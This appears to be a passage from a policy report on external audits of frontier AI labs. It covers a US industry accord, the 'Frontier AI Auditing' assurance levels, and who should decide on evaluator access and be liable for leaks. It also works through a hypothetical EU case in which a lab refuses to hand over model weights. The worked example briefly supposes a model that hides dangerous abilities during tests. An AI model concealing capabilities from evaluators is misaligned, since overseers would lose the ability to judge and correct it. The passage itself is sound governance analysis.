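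The one-page text describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside "auditor or evaluator" checks the monitoring again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

The outside party's job is to assess the company's controls. The Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The Accord also doesn't promise anyone access to an unreleased model. The June executive order on early access, by contrast, concerns the models themselves, and an earlier draft included a request for 90 days with them, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

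Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who may serve as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with very different assessments. For example, Anthropic could name METR's embedded team as its outside evaluator, while a competitor could hire an accounting firm to read its policies for a week. The objection is correct, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter qualifications.

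The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. Monitoring model safety seems broader than checking controls and could require access to models. The companies also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will check those controls. This order may let the auditors influence the standards, but a company could also write standards that it knows its chosen auditor will accept.

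Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and nobody can enforce it directly, though its text allows for lawmakers to adopt its measures later. The Federal Trade Commission may be able to enforce it indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive the public. The commission's chairman leads the administration's AI task force together with the director of national intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission could act against a company that advertised an outside audit that never happened, but probably not against one that hired a lenient auditor and described the work accurately.

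### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January, months before the Accord, sets out a much more detailed plan. It proposes that independent auditors use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify companies' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models.

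The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far a reader can rely on the conclusion. Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels instead measure how much an evaluator gets to see. An audit could have deep access but low assurance if the auditor saw the model's activations but had to take the company's word that this was the model in use.

| Level | What readers can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
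|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit, mainly of a particular system, found certain properties, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice; proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The auditor looked at risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
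| AAL-3 | The conclusion depends on fewer untested assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification has ruled out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's placement at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, but its six people can't assess the whole company. OpenAI's arrangements are further from AAL-2, because each assessor has a separate task and nobody has to combine the results.

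To protect secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share at all. This would reduce leaks, but the auditor would have to trust the summary, so the method seems to suit the lower assurance levels better than AAL-4.

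Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, work under standard terms that prevent a company from seeking out a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and a job at an AI company. An audit result would expire once its assumptions no longer held, such as after a change to the model. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while the public might get a redacted one.

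Several of the authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and would benefit if demand grew. The authors acknowledge that the plan requires many more auditors than now exist, somebody to oversee them, and clear rules on liability. For now, the proposal is most useful as a set of terms for describing audits. If the Accord's signatories had to state the assurance level of their audits, outsiders could see at once whether a company's audit was only a week of document review.

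### Who should decide

A lab, an accredited auditor, a regulator or a joint panel could make the final decision on access. A joint panel might have members from labs, evaluators and the government, with a neutral chair. The table shows how each arrangement would probably work.

| | The lab | An accredited auditor | A regulator | A joint panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the researchers? | The lab | The audit firm, though the lab usually hires the firm | The regulator, from an open call or a list | The panel |
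| Who certifies their security? | The lab's own security team | The body that accredits the firm | The regulator, or a specialist that it appoints | An assessor whom both sides accept |
| Who hears a refusal? | Nobody outside the lab | The accrediting body, which can't order the lab to give access | The regulator, and then a court | The panel, whose rulings bind only if a law or contract says so |
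| Who is liable for a leak? | Whoever the contract names | The auditor, up to the limit of its insurance | Often unclear, because special rules govern claims against public bodies | Nobody, unless the panel's founding agreement settles it |

A lab can act quickly and knows its own secrets best, so it can reasonably decide on low-risk access, such as queries to a model with its safeguards on. It shouldn't decide alone when it has a reason to avoid the research's results. No lab has to explain publicly why it turned a researcher away, so nobody can tell how many refusals were really about security.

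An accredited auditor depends on its clients' fees and can't compel them to cooperate, so using one works well for routine audits but poorly for disputes.

Only a regulator, of the four, can compel a lab that refuses access. But a regulator has its own interests, as the American restrictions on British testers showed. If it orders access and then rules on the lab's objection, it is deciding a dispute to which it is a party. Courts can correct this, but usually not within the weeks before a release.

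A joint panel could hear objections sooner. Its members would need clearance to see the security evidence, and any member from a rival lab would have to withdraw. The panel would also be another small group with valuable secrets, and a unanimity requirement could delay an evaluation until the model was released.

In the best arrangement, the regulator would choose the researchers from a list, an accredited firm would check their security, and two or three technical specialists would rule within a week on whether an objection was sound. The lab would have to grant whatever access they approved. For a dispute between a government and a company, this seems more practical than a permanent panel representing every interest.

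Liability is the hardest issue to settle, whoever decides on access. Even METR, which receives large donations, could not pay for the loss of a current frontier model, so unlimited liability would drive evaluators out. A workable rule would make each party responsible for leaks from the systems it controls, cap the evaluator's liability at an amount it can insure, and assign the rest to the lab or, if a regulator ordered the access, to the state.

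### A worked example: the lab refuses an order

In a hypothetical case, a lab sells model A in Europe. It also has model B, a more advanced version of A that only its staff use. It plans to release B in ten weeks. The EU's scientific panel warns that A may hide dangerous abilities during tests. The Commission orders white-box access to both models for three university experts. It wants both sets of weights copied to the Commission's own server within 15 working days. The lab refuses because it believes a foreign intelligence service could break into that server.

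| Stage | What the EU rules provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The order covers B | The power applies to general-purpose models on the EU market | Whether it reaches a model that the lab plans to sell but hasn't released |
| The lab objects to the copy | Access must suit the purpose; authorities may request only what they strictly need | Whether a security risk can justify a refusal, and who decides |
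| The lab objects to the experts | It can send reasoned observations on their qualifications and independence | Whether weak security is a valid ground for such an objection |
| The lab asks for more time | It can request an extension, with reasons, before the deadline | Whether the deadline is suspended while the Commission considers the request |
| The Commission prepares a fine | Preliminary findings, then at least 21 days to answer | How much an honest security concern should reduce the fine |
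| The Commission tries to stop B's release | Urgent interim measures, if the Commission sees an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage | Whether the refusal itself is evidence of that risk |
| The weights leak | Experts must protect what they receive, and the Commission can dismiss them | Who pays |

The lab's best argument against handing over a copy of the weights is that the July regulation lets the European Commission demand "access to model weights" but doesn't specify that the weights have to leave the lab. The lab could therefore offer to let the experts run their own code on the servers that hold the weights, and return activations and gradients to them. If the experts only want to find out whether the model recognises tests, this offer gives them nearly everything they need, and the demand for a copy looks excessive. If the Commission suspects that the lab would swap the model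 or spy on the experts, the offer doesn't address its concern unless somebody independent can verify the setup.

No neutral body decides between these positions, because the Commission both issued the order and assesses the objection. It also assesses the lab's complaints about the experts. It may dismiss an expert if the lab's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify, which is a high standard. The criteria for experts are competence, independence and diligence, so the lab would have to argue that somebody who stores secrets carelessly isn't diligent.

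The lab can challenge the order in the EU's courts within two months. Suing doesn't suspend the order by itself, so the lab would also have to ask the court for an urgent suspension. Its case for suspension would be fairly strong, because a later judgment couldn't undo the theft of the weights. But a suspension could delay the experts' access to B until after the release, which would defeat much of the purpose of the evaluation.

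A fine is unlikely to arrive within ten weeks. If the lab has a turnover of €20 billion, it might prefer even the maximum fine of €600 million to the theft of its best model. An interim measure blocking B's sale in Europe would put more pressure on the lab. But the measure mentioned in the regulation covers only sales, and it is unclear whether the Commission could also stop the lab's own staff from using B. If it couldn't, the version with the fewest outside checks would keep running inside the company throughout the dispute.

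Suppose the lab complies and somebody steals the weights from the Commission's server. The regulation has no rule on compensation. Under the EU treaties, the Union must compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause while performing their duties, but the lab would have to prove unlawful conduct and show that the breach began on the Commission's systems and not on its own network. If the thief got in through a university expert's laptop instead, the lab might have to sue the expert, the university, the Commission or all of them, possibly in different courts. The Commission could prevent much of this by stating in the access decision who is responsible for each system and by leaving the weights on the lab's servers.
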